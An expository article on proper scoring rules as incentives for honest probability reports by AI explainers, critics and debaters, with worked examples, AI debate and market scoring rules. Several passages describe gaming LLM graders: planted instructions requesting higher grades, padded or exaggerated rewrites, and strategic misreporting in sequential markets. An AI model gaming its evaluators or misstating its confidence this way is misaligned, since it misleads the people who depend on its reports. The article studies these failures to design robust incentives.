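# Proper Scoring Rules as Incentives for Honesty in AI Explanation and Debate Protocols, and Where They Fail

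## What a proper scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a forecaster's payment from the probability they stated and what happened. The rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest average payment can do no better than to state the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability earns them less on average.

Proper scoring rules come from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier's 1950 paper with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and John McCarthy's 1956 paper with the first clear statement of that property. In a letter, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman, based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, so that "he will tell you his actual subjective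 probabilities". Economists later used the same rules to learn what people believe, and forecasting websites use them to rank their users. Machine learning uses them, with the sign reversed, as loss functions, which training minimizes.

AI safety researchers have a newer use for proper scoring rules. An AI system may know far more about a question than the person who has to act on its answer. One response is to have AI systems explain, challenge and judge claims, and to score the systems so that honesty is their best strategy. The score can be a reward during training or a number that the system tries to maximize when it runs.

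### A claim about some code

Suppose a software team wants to know whether a new function can ever write past the end of its memory buffer, a common source of security holes. An AI explainer claims that it cannot and gives reasons. An AI critic looks for an input that breaks the function or a gap in the reasoning. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads both and decides whether the code goes into the product. Some weeks later, a verification tool checks the function exhaustively and returns a yes or a no. This last step, the settlement, fixes the outcome against which the team scores the reports.

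Write y = 1 if the explainer's claim holds and y = 0 if it fails. The explainer attaches to its claim a probability r that y will be 1. Its real belief, which nobody else can see, is q. A scoring rule S gives it S(r, 1) if the claim holds and S(r, 0) if it fails, so its expected score is

q × S(r, 1) + (1 − q) × S(r, 0).

In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use, the rule is proper if r = q makes this sum as large as possible whatever q may be, and strictly proper if no other r does as well. (Much of the recent literature writes scores as penalties to minimize. Only the sign changes.)

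Most applications use one of two strictly proper rules. The Brier score, or quadratic score, is 1 − (y − r)², so the explainer loses the squared gap between its report r and the outcome y. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the explainer gave to what actually happened, which is ln r if the claim holds and ln(1 − r) if it fails. Published versions of the Brier score differ by a constant or a factor, but as Waghmare and Ziegel note, multiplying a score by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report.

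Now suppose the explainer's true belief is 0.7. If it reports 0.7 under the Brier score, it scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when the claim holds and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when it fails, for an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it overstates its confidence and reports 0.9, it scores 0.99 when the claim holds and 0.19 when it fails, and the average drops to 0.75. In general, an explainer that believes q and reports r has an expected Brier score of 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². It controls only the last term, which is zero when r equals q.

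Paying the explainer r if the claim holds and 1 − r if it fails rewards exaggeration, though it looks just as reasonable because the explainer gets more for putting more probability on the truth. With a belief of 0.7, its average payment is 0.3 + 0.4r, which rises with r, so it earns 0.58 by reporting honestly and 0.70 by reporting certainty. Even an explainer with a belief of 0.51 does best by reporting 1. Gneiting and Raftery single out this linear score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

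A plain right-or-wrong score is proper but not strictly proper. It gives the explainer 1 point for putting more than half its probability on what happened, 0 for putting less than half, and half a point for reporting exactly 0.5. An explainer whose belief is above one half maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly, but any other report above one half does equally well. The judge can therefore infer from the report only which side of one half the belief lies on.

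| Report, when the true belief is 0.7 | Brier | Log | Linear | Right or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

*Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, by Frongillo and Waggoner, gives a one-line proof that honest reporting maximizes the expected log score. An agent that believes q but reports r loses, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is zero when q and r are the same and positive otherwise. For a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.9, it is about 0.15, the difference between the two entries in the log column.

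### Why it works: tangents to a curve

Under any proper scoring rule, an honest explainer's average score is a convex function of its belief q, which ranges from 0 to 1. For the Brier score, the graph of this function is a shallow bowl, G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q). Its height is 1 at both ends, where the explainer is certain, and 0.75 in the middle.

A straight line that touches the underside of the bowl at 0.7 meets the left edge of the picture at 0.51 and the right edge at 0.91, which are the two possible payments for a report of 0.7. The line's height above any belief is the payment an agent with that belief would expect from reporting 0.7. Every other report has its own line, which touches the bowl at that report. If an explainer believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, its expected payment is the height of the 0.9 line above 0.7, which is 0.75, slightly below the bowl. Because the bowl curves upward everywhere,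 each line lies below it except where they touch, so an agent maximizes its expected payment only by reporting what it believes.

In symbols, with G′ for the slope of the curve,

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − r G′(r).

Any convex curve (one that never bends downward) yields a proper scoring rule when put into these formulas, and a convex curve with no straight stretches yields a strictly proper one. Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex curve, apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores. Wang and Yu (2026) prove this converse in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*. For any fixed report, the expected payment plotted against the belief is a straight line, because it is two payments weighted by q and 1 − q. If the rule is proper, an honest agent gets the highest of these lines at every belief, and the maximum of a set of straight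 lines is always convex. The linear payment is not proper, because its lines all cross at one half, and to the right of that point the line for a report of 1 lies above all the others, including the honest one.

McCarthy published this characterization in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it from finite lists of outcomes to almost any kind of forecast. McCarthy's original version had an error affecting the case of two possible outcomes, which is the yes-or-no case here. He recalled that a colleague found the error, but that he had lost interest by then and never worked out what was wrong.

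The curve need not be smooth. Say that shipping sound code is worth 1 to the team, shipping broken code is worth −3, and holding the code back is worth 0. A judge who trusts the report should ship when the reported probability that the code is sound is above 0.75. If the team passes its gain or loss on to the explainer, the explainer's best average payment is 0 for any belief q up to 0.75 and 4q − 3 for any higher q. The curve is flat and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex and the payment is proper. It is not strictly proper, since an explainer that believes 0.7 loses nothing by reporting 0.2. Wang and Yu show that every decision problem generates a proper scoring rule in this way. Under a strictly proper rule, any misreport lowers the explainer's average payment, even if it would not change the judge's decision.

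### Belief is not truth

A proper scoring rule makes it optimal for the agent to report what it believes, even when that belief is wrong. Suppose the explainer misreads a loop and sincerely gives the claim a probability of 0.95, but the function does overflow. Its best report is still 0.95, so the judge receives that number. At settlement the explainer earns 1 − 0.95², a little under 0.10. That low score may help the explainer improve, but it comes too late to affect this decision.

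Proper rules give agents some reason to become better informed. Suppose an explainer's belief is 0.7, and it could run a test that would move that belief to 0.9 with probability 3/4 and to 0.1 otherwise. An honest explainer with either of those beliefs expects a Brier score of 0.91, against 0.79 without the test, so the test is worth running if the effort is equivalent to losing less than 0.12 points. The gain arises because the expected score is a convex function of belief, so spreading beliefs out from 0.7 raises it on average. McCarthy considered this incentive in 1956. His weatherman could perform experiments at his own expense, and the aim was to make him perform the ones his employer would have chosen. Properness alone doesn't guarantee that the incentive is large enough, because that also depends on the shape of the curve and the effort required.

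A higher score also doesn't prove that one explainer is better than another. An explainer that honestly reports 50% on claims that are true half the time averages 0.75, while one given easy claims can approach 1 with no more skill. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same questions.

### Other agents, and AI debate

The explainer's payment so far is its Brier score, which depends only on its report and the verification result, not on anything the critic or judge does. The critic's arguments may change what the explainer believes, but reporting whatever it ends up believing is still best. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best no matter what the others do. This is about as strong as an incentive guarantee gets, because the explainer doesn't need to guess how anyone else will behave.

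Many protocols can offer only a weaker guarantee, because they reward one agent according to what another says or does. The usual standard for them is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by departing alone. If two friends lose each other in a city and both go to the station, they are in equilibrium, because neither would gain by waiting somewhere else. The same would be true if both had gone to the cathedral. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium therefore shows that no agent gains by being dishonest if the others are honest. It doesn't show whether there are other equilibria or which one the agents will reach. Peer prediction, which scores agents against each other's reports when nobody can observe the truth, has only this weaker guarantee in its basic form.

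AI debate also rests on an equilibrium. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In the code example, the critic might say that an empty input breaks the function, the explainer might point to the line that rejects empty inputs, and the judge would need to check only that line.

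The case for debate depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues state and treat as an empirical matter, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, they hope that in every equilibrium both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They draw an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge limited to quick, polynomial-time checks could, with perfect debaters, settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels chosen by the debaters. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

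That is very different from judging arguments in English. Soon afterwards, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the questions of whether true statements still have an advantage when they are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Experiments since then have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the improvement named in its title, and cites one earlier study in which debate did not make judges more accurate and another in which it did. In theoretical work, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) keeps the zero-sum game and counts how often the protocol has to consult a human rater.

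Debate in this form differs from a scoring rule because the judge's verdict determines whether a debater wins, whereas a scored explainer states a probability and is scored against the outcome once the question is settled. A debater therefore has the same reason to argue as forcefully as it can whether it is 70% or 99% confident in its answer. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, lists combining the two ideas as a direction for future research, using a payment scheme under which debating agents both reveal what they privately know and update correctly on what the other has revealed.

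### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that honest reporting maximizes expected score is short because the definition of a proper scoring rule assumes a lot. For the explainer, these assumptions amount to seven conditions.

- Whoever pays the explainer observes the outcome before paying.
- The report does not affect the outcome, so the function is exactly as likely to overflow whatever number the explainer states.
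- The explainer has no other stake in the report, and the score is all that it gains or loses by stating one number instead of another.
- The explainer values expected score, which is what Wu means by a rational agent and what economists call being risk neutral.
- The explainer acts alone, with no arrangement to coordinate reports or share payments with other scored agents.
- The explainer does not choose what the team scores, and this covers any action of its own that the question is about, a case that *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) takes up.
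- The explainer can find the best report, an ability that, according to *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, researchers typically assume when they assess such methods.

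## Choosing what to score, the rule and the stakes

So far the explainer has stated one probability about one claim. Real explanations are paragraphs of text, but a scoring rule only works on numbers, so the designer has to decide how to get numbers from the text, which formula to apply to them, and how much a point of score is worth.

### Scoring written text

*ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) presents a way to score text that keeps the guarantee of an ordinary scoring rule. The setting is peer grading, where students review each other's homework and someone then has to grade the reviews. The instructor's review of the same homework serves as the outcome. A language model reads the reviews but never assigns a grade. The procedure has four steps.

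1. The model reads all the instructor's reviews for one assignment and lists the points they raise, such as "the base case is correct". This list is the rubric.
2. For each rubric point, the model marks whether each instructor review agrees (1) or disagrees (0). The share of 1s is the prior, which is the probability that someone who hasn't seen a particular submission should give that point.
3. The model reads the student's review and marks each point 1, 0 or "not mentioned".
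4. A program replaces "not mentioned" with the prior and applies a proper scoring rule to each point, comparing the student's marks with the instructor's.

For the code explanation, the rubric might contain "the loop index stays below the buffer length" and "every caller passes the right length", and a later audit would settle whether each claim is true.

The three marks can't express that a student is 70% sure. Wu and Hartline assume that students either know a point or know nothing about it, which they say fits their data. An explainer with graded beliefs needs the general version in Wu's dissertation, in which the reading model returns a probability for each point. The designer can fix the vocabulary in advance, for example by defining "likely incorrect" as an 80% chance of an error.

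If the model reads the text perfectly, the procedure is proper, because the text affects the score only through the marks. But the procedure elicits the student's belief about what the instructor's review will contain. If the instructor reliably misses a certain kind of mistake, a student who knows this does best by not mentioning mistakes of that kind.

Reading models make errors, and the effect on the guarantee depends on where they occur. A bad summary in the first step produces a poor rubric, but honesty about the points on it is still the best strategy. With the three marks, honesty also remains best if the model reads the instructor correctly and inverts a student's clear statement less than half the time. For graded beliefs, Wu proves a weaker guarantee. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and the model's reading of a report is off by ε on average, a dishonest text can gain at most 2ε over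 an honest one. Errors in reading the outcome add a similar amount.

However badly the model reads, a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't score higher on average than by writing "I don't know". The model turns whatever the student writes, including instructions meant to trick it, into some set of marks. The matching instructor review is equally likely to be any of the instructor reviews for that assignment, so under a proper rule no set of marks has a higher expected score than the prior. This result doesn't cover a student who has read the homework and also manipulates the model.

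Wu and Hartline tested the method with GPT-4 on 628 reviews from three university courses. They ranked the students by average score and compared the ranking with the instructor's grades for the reviews. The most consistent variant, which used only the two topics with the most rubric points, had rank correlations of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.63 (1 would be an identical ranking). Its correlations with the students' overall course grades were 0.65, 0.63 and 0.59, while those of the instructor's review grades were 0.55, 0.48 and 0.47. Each course had only 12 to 24 students, so small differences mean little. When they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the reading model in two of the courses, the correlation with the instructor's review grades fell to 0.18 and 0.11, mainly because of poor summaries.

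A scoring rule can be proper but useless. Giving every review the same score is proper, for example, because no lie can improve the score. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, therefore search among proper rules for the one closest to the instructor's grades. Each rubric point has six possible scores, one for each combination of three marks and two outcomes. Properness puts linear constraints on these scores, so finding the best fit is a convex problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. On grades out of 10, the fitted rule had a mean squared error of 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the average grade. Its correlation with the grades of individual reviews was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for an averaged rule without fitting. In the assignment plotted in the paper, the fitted scores depended heavily on what students wrote about correctness and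 hardly at all on what they wrote about clarity.

### Asking a model for a grade

Showing a language model both reviews and asking for a grade would be much simpler. In Wu and Hartline's two undergraduate courses, the model's grades matched the instructor better than their own method did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.73, but the correlation was only 0.43 in the graduate course.

Such a grade doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. Suppose the grader gives credit for each comment that matches the instructor's and ignores the rest. A student who thinks there is a 10% chance that the instructor complained about notation should then complain about notation, and about everything else that comes to mind. Under a Brier score, asserting that complaint with certainty would give the student an expected penalty 0.81 higher than reporting 10%. Lu and colleagues warn that fabricated comments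 may raise the expected score when a language model does the grading.

Planted instructions also work. Wu and Hartline added a sentence to each review asking for a slightly higher grade, and GPT-4's grades rose by an average of 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt had warned it about manipulation.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, ran a broader test on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They rewrote texts without adding information, for example by appending filler or making every claim more extreme. When four models graded the texts directly, scores rose significantly in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. Graders also rewarded plausible writing with little substance. For a set of medical questions, another model regenerated the answers from minimal context, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the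 new answers more than a standard deviation above the originals.

The same paper describes a more robust way to use a model. The method splits the reference text into single statements, asks the model whether the candidate text supports each one, and subtracts the support for statements from an unrelated reference. None of the 30 tests raised this score, though it usually agreed less well with human ratings than direct grading did. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the tests as a direct grader and none when it answered these narrow questions, so the weakness came from asking for an overall grade. But the manipulations were fixed in advance, whereas a model in training would keep trying new ones.

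### What a lie costs: Brier and log

Strictly proper rules differ in how much a given lie costs. For an agent that believes q and reports r, the expected cost is the average score for honesty minus the average score for r. In the picture of the bowl and its tangents, this is the gap at q between the curve G and the line that touches the curve at r:

cost = G(q) − G(r) − (q − r) G′(r).

For the Brier score, the cost is the squared gap (q − r)², as before. For the log score, G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and the cost becomes

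q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the believed to the stated probability, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the agent's believed probabilities.

The table gives the losses for a belief of 0.7. Its last column uses a hybrid rule that gives a reward of r if the claim holds and r + ln(1 − r) if it fails. The rule comes from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

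| Report, when the true belief is 0.7 | Brier | Log | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| 0.72 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.130 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.730 |
| 1 | 0.090 | ∞ | ∞ |

The log column is larger throughout, but that alone is no reason to prefer the log score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) writes both rules with a free positive multiplier, so a designer could use a bigger one for Brier. However, a multiplier can't change how the penalty for lying varies with the agent's belief. Under Brier, a lie of a given size reduces the expected score by the same amount whatever the belief and the direction of the lie. Under the log score, a small lie of size d at belief q reduces it by about d²/(2q(1 − q)), which is twice the Brier reduction at a belief of 0.5 and about 50 times the Brier reduction at 0.99.

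The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the explainer believes that the function has a 1 in 100 chance of overflowing but reports 1 in 1,000. A team that relies on many such reports will ship ten times as many security holes as it expects. The lie worsens the explainer's expected score by 0.00008 under the Brier rule and by 0.014 under the log rule, about 170 times as much.

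This steepness is also the log score's drawback. An explainer that reports certainty and is wrong scores minus infinity, and a single bad claim can outweigh thousands of good ones. Brier scores stay between 0 and 1.

Designers often fix this by putting a floor under the log score. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, points out that the score is no longer proper if the floor works by counting any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. The floor limits the loss from being wrong, but a report of certainty still earns the full score for being right, so an explainer that is more than about 99.7% sure does best to report 100%. Limiting the reports themselves to between 0.001 and 0.999 avoids this, because an explainer with a more extreme belief then does best to report the nearest allowed value.

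Which rule suits training depends on how the score reaches the model. The log score corrects confident errors faster when the trainer knows the right answer and adjusts the model's probability directly. If the model produces its probability r with the usual logistic function, the log score changes that function's input in proportion to y − r, where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The Brier score changes it in proportion to 2(y − r) r(1 − r), which is about 50 times weaker for a model that puts 0.99 on a false claim. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends direct training whenever labels are known, because it reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the noise of sampling. An explainer that writes its confidence in words usually needs reinforcement learning, where the score is a reward given after the model answers. A bounded reward is safer in that case,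 and *AlphaBet* uses the Brier score with no floor.

The hybrid suits a designer who fears overconfidence more than caution. At a belief of 0.7, the penalty for overstating by 0.2 is nearly three times the penalty for understating by 0.2. Tan and colleagues trained small language models with rules ranging from lenient to harsh on overconfidence, and the models' stated confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction.

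### How much a point is worth

Multiplying a Brier score by b multiplies the expected penalty for every lie by b. That penalty grows with the square of the lie, so small lies lose little. An explainer that believes 0.70 and reports 0.72 loses b × 0.0004 points in expectation. Even with b = 100 that is 0.04 points, and a slight reward for sounding confident would outweigh it. Any smooth rule behaves this way for small lies, because the expected penalty is the gap between a curve and its tangent, which widens slowly near the point where they touch.

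A larger b helps outweigh temptations of a fixed size, such as saving the effort of careful thought. It doesn't make small lies easier to detect in training, because it multiplies the noise along with the signal. On a single claim, reporting 0.72 instead of an honest 0.70 changes the score by +0.0116 or −0.0284, depending on the outcome. The average change is −0.0004, and distinguishing that from zero takes about 8,400 settled claims. A larger b also doesn't help with a reading model's errors. If the model misreads probabilities by 0.05 on average, Wu's bound allows a dishonest text to gain up to 0.1b, which is more than the 0.04b average penalty under the Brier score for turning 0.7 into 0.9.

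There can also be an upper limit on b. Tan and colleagues show that when a model picks the answer it is scored on and earns one point for being correct, a Brier penalty with b above 1 can reward deliberate errors.

### Rules that reward effort

A designer usually can't raise b without limit, so the choice of rule matters too. Which rule gives an agent the strongest incentive to make an effort when scores must stay between 0 and 1? Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) answer this in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* for an agent that either makes an effort or doesn't. They choose the rule that maximizes the gap between the agent's expected score after the effort and its expected score from reporting the prior.

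The best curve is a V with its tip at the prior. If the prior is 0.7, the explainer in effect says whether the claim is more or less likely than 0.7. If it says "more", it scores 0.71 when the claim holds and 0 when it fails. If it says "less", it scores 1 when the claim fails and 0.29 when it holds. Without new information, either answer scores 0.5 on average. The test described earlier, which moves the explainer's belief from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.1, raises its expected score by 0.12 under Brier and 0.21 under this rule.

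However, the V-shaped rule does not reward precision. It is proper but not strictly proper, so an explainer that believes 0.75 has the same expected score if it reports 0.99. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes it strictly proper, but the reward for precision is then tiny too. The rule suits a judge who needs to know only which side of the prior the truth is on.

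It also requires the designer to know the prior. If the best rule for a given situation would offer an incentive of c, Brier may offer as little as c², which is 0.01 when c is 0.1. But no single rule chosen without knowing the prior can improve on Brier's worst case by more than a factor of 32. That makes Brier a reasonable default for a designer who knows little about the claims it will score.

Effort often comes in small steps. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, a 2021 paper by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) summarizes, considers an expert who must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads and can pay a fixed cost for each practice flip. Under a V-shaped rule, another flip is worth buying only if it might move the expert's belief across the tip. Under a rule whose curve bends everywhere, each further flip raises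 the expected score. The 2021 paper defines an index of the expected error in the expert's final report under each rule and identifies the one proper rule that minimizes it.

Rubrics raise a different difficulty, because averaging the score over many points dilutes the reward for learning any of them. Suppose there are 20 points, each with a prior of one half, and careful work reveals each one with probability 1/20. Under an average of V-shaped scores, the work raises the expected score by 0.025. If the explainer may instead choose one point after doing the work and be scored on that point alone, the gain is 0.32, because it will probably have learned at least one. Li and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive.

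In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) study an agent who can decide separately how hard to work on each task. They find that one of two simple rules always comes within a constant factor of the best. One adds up the separate scores and caps the total at the maximum, and the other gives the maximum score if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise.

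Scoring a single point gives a noisier measure of quality. In Lu and colleagues' peer-grading data, the version that scored only the student's best point had a squared error of 18.4 against the instructor's grades, roughly twice that of the plain average.

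## Paying explainers for improving a forecast

When several explainers assess the same claim, a market scoring rule keeps a single shared forecast and rewards each explainer for how much it improves that forecast. If the team instead gave each explainer its own log score, it would reward every explainer in full, including any that merely copied an earlier answer, and would still have to combine their probabilities.

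### One shared forecast

The economist Robin Hanson introduced market scoring rules in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) and analyzed their cost in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A sponsor, here the software team, posts an opening forecast. Any explainer may then replace the current forecast with its own. At settlement, each explainer receives the score of the forecast it made and pays the score of the forecast it replaced:

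payment = S(new forecast, y) − S(old forecast, y).

An explainer can't change the score of the old forecast, so it should maximize the expected score of the new one. Under a strictly proper rule, it does this by reporting its true belief. If it agrees with the current forecast, it can leave the forecast alone and earn nothing. If it disagrees, it expects a profit, which under the log score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its belief and the current forecast.

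Suppose the forecast opens at 0.5, and explainers A, B and C honestly move it to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Explainer | Change in forecast | Payment if the claim holds | Payment if it fails | Payment the explainer expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.082 |
| B | 0.7 to 0.4 | −0.560 | 0.693 | 0.192 |
| C | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.693 | −1.099 | 0.335 |
| Total | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.470 | −0.916 | |

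The claim is true. B expected to gain but loses 0.560 because it moved the forecast the wrong way. C earns twice as much as A, largely because B had left the forecast so low. An explainer that can report more than once may therefore profit by waiting, or by misleading the others first. The guarantee of honesty thus covers only explainers that report once or ignore their later rewards.

Each forecast between the opening and the last one adds its score to one explainer's payment and subtracts it from the next explainer's, so the payments total ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470. No forecast can exceed 1, so the sponsor can lose at most ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.693, however many explainers take part. Paying three explainers separately, each by log score measured from the same opening forecast, could cost three times as much. Wang and Yu give the limit as b ln n for n possible outcomes, when the opening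 forecast gives each outcome the same probability and scores are multiplied by b.

The sponsor can lower its expected cost by opening with its own belief. If it believes 0.9 and opens there, then by Hanson's formula its expected cost is at most 0.325, even if the explainers become certain of the truth. In the worst case, the claim is false, the explainers have worked that out, and the sponsor pays ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

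The same scheme can run as a betting market with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price it calculates. It sells "yes" shares, which pay 1 if the claim holds, and "no" shares, which pay 1 if it fails. When traders hold x yes shares and z no shares, they have paid in total

C(x, z) − C(0, 0), where C(x, z) = ln(eˣ + eᶻ),

and the price of a yes share is eˣ/(eˣ + eᶻ), which serves as the forecast. To move the price from 0.5 to 0.7, explainer A buys 0.847 yes shares for 0.511. If the claim holds, the shares pay 0.847 and A's profit is 0.336. If it fails, A loses the 0.511. Both match the table. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) shows that this translation works for strictly proper rules in general, under mild smoothness conditions.

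### Why reasons help

A market of this kind gives the team a number but no reasons for it. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tell Me Why* that the lack of reasons also makes the number worse. When explainers draw on overlapping evidence, their probabilities don't show how much of it they share, so whoever combines them may count the same evidence twice.

Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and A and B would each give it a probability of 0.8 based on their own evidence. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. The right combined forecast therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

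| Evidence both have seen | Further evidence each has alone | Combined odds | Combined probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 4 to 1 | None | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 to 2 (against the claim) | 8 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 0.97 |

A judge who sees only two reports of 0.8 must give the same answer in every row. In the paper's model, the judge does best by adding the log odds and multiplying the sum by 1/(1 + (t − 1)ρ), where t is the number of explainers and ρ is the average share of evidence that any two have in common. With two explainers and ρ = 0.5, this gives odds of about 6.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. If A and B also give their rationales (the evidence behind their beliefs), the judge can count a shared test result once and get each row right.

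In the model, the gain from rationales can be measured in units of the average shift in log odds from one explainer's evidence. With ρ = 0.5, five bare forecasts are worth 1.67 units, and no number of them can be worth more than 2. With rationales, the total depends on how quickly new explainers run out of new evidence to contribute. If they run out as fast as the model allows, five explainers are worth 1.94 units and the limit is still 2, so rationales let the judge get close to the limit with fewer explainers but don't raise it. If new evidence runs out half as fast, four explainers with rationales are worth 2.10 units, more than any number without them. Rationales add nothing when ρ is 0, because there is no overlap to remove, or when ρ is 1, because all the explainers know the same things.

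These figures depend on strong assumptions. All the agents start from the same prior and update by Bayes' rule, their evidence follows a normal distribution, and the evidence of any two agents overlaps to the same degree. Two further assumptions are that a rationale lets readers identify each piece of evidence exactly and that writing one never changes its author's belief.

### The deliberation mechanism

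Srinivasan and colleagues then design payments to elicit these rationales. A principal, here the software team, wants a forecast. A supervisor acts as the judge and has no evidence of its own. The explainers, called experts in the paper, arrive one at a time.

1. An explainer reads all the earlier reports and the supervisor's past forecasts, and forms a belief.
2. It sends the supervisor a probability and, if it chooses to make the effort, a rationale.
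3. The supervisor updates its own belief and gives the principal a forecast.
4. After the last explainer, the principal learns the outcome and pays everyone.

The supervisor earns a log score for its forecast at every step, measured relative to the prior. Each explainer earns the change in the supervisor's log score from the step before its report to the step after, times a multiplier a. This is Hanson's payment, except that the explainer is paid for improving the supervisor's forecast instead of its own. If the claim is true and the supervisor's forecasts are 0.5 (the prior), 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the three explainers earn 0.336, −0.560 and 0.693 times their multipliers. The supervisor earns ln(0.7/0.5) + ln(0.4/0.5) + ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.583.

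The multiplier *a* has to be large enough to make writing a rationale worth the effort. If that effort is equivalent to 0.1 points and the rationale raises the supervisor's score by 0.02 on average, *a* must be above 5. Later explainers usually have less to add, so they need larger multipliers, but with unequal multipliers the intermediate forecasts no longer cancel out of the total payment. Suppose one explainer with a multiplier of 1 lowers the forecast from 0.5 to 0.1, and the next, with a multiplier of 5, raises it to 0.9. If the claim holds, the principal pays them 9.4 in total. With a multiplier of 5 for both, it could never have paid more than 5 ln 2, or about 3.5. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sponsor's loss bounded by using a different payment, in which stakes shrink as evidence accumulates.

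### Making explainers write their reasons down

For the supervisor, honesty is a dominant strategy, because each of its forecasts earns a separate log score.

If the explainers are honest too, the supervisor adopts the latest explainer's probability, because that explainer has read everything the supervisor has read and also has its own evidence. But then an explainer has no reason to write a rationale. Reporting "0.8" moves the forecast to 0.8 either way, and leaving out the rationale saves effort. Rationales benefit later explainers, who can see which of their evidence is new, and through them the supervisor. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the supervisor's expected score is higher with rationales whenever ρ is strictly between 0 and 1.

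Their solution is for the supervisor to commit in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. A report that says only "0.8" then doesn't change the forecast, so it earns nothing. They conclude that if the multiplier is large enough, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which every explainer writes a rationale and everyone is honest. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium for games in which agents move in sequence and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

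The commitment conflicts with the supervisor's incentive. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and a trusted explainer reports 0.8 without reasons. The supervisor then believes 0.8, so keeping the forecast at 0.5 loses it 0.193 points on average. An explainer that expects the supervisor to accept the report anyway will skip the rationale. The paper assumes that the supervisor can credibly commit, and it suggests using a language model as the supervisor, since it would not need payment. A team could also enforce the rule with ordinary software that passes on only reports that include reasons, though something would still have to decide what counts as a reason.

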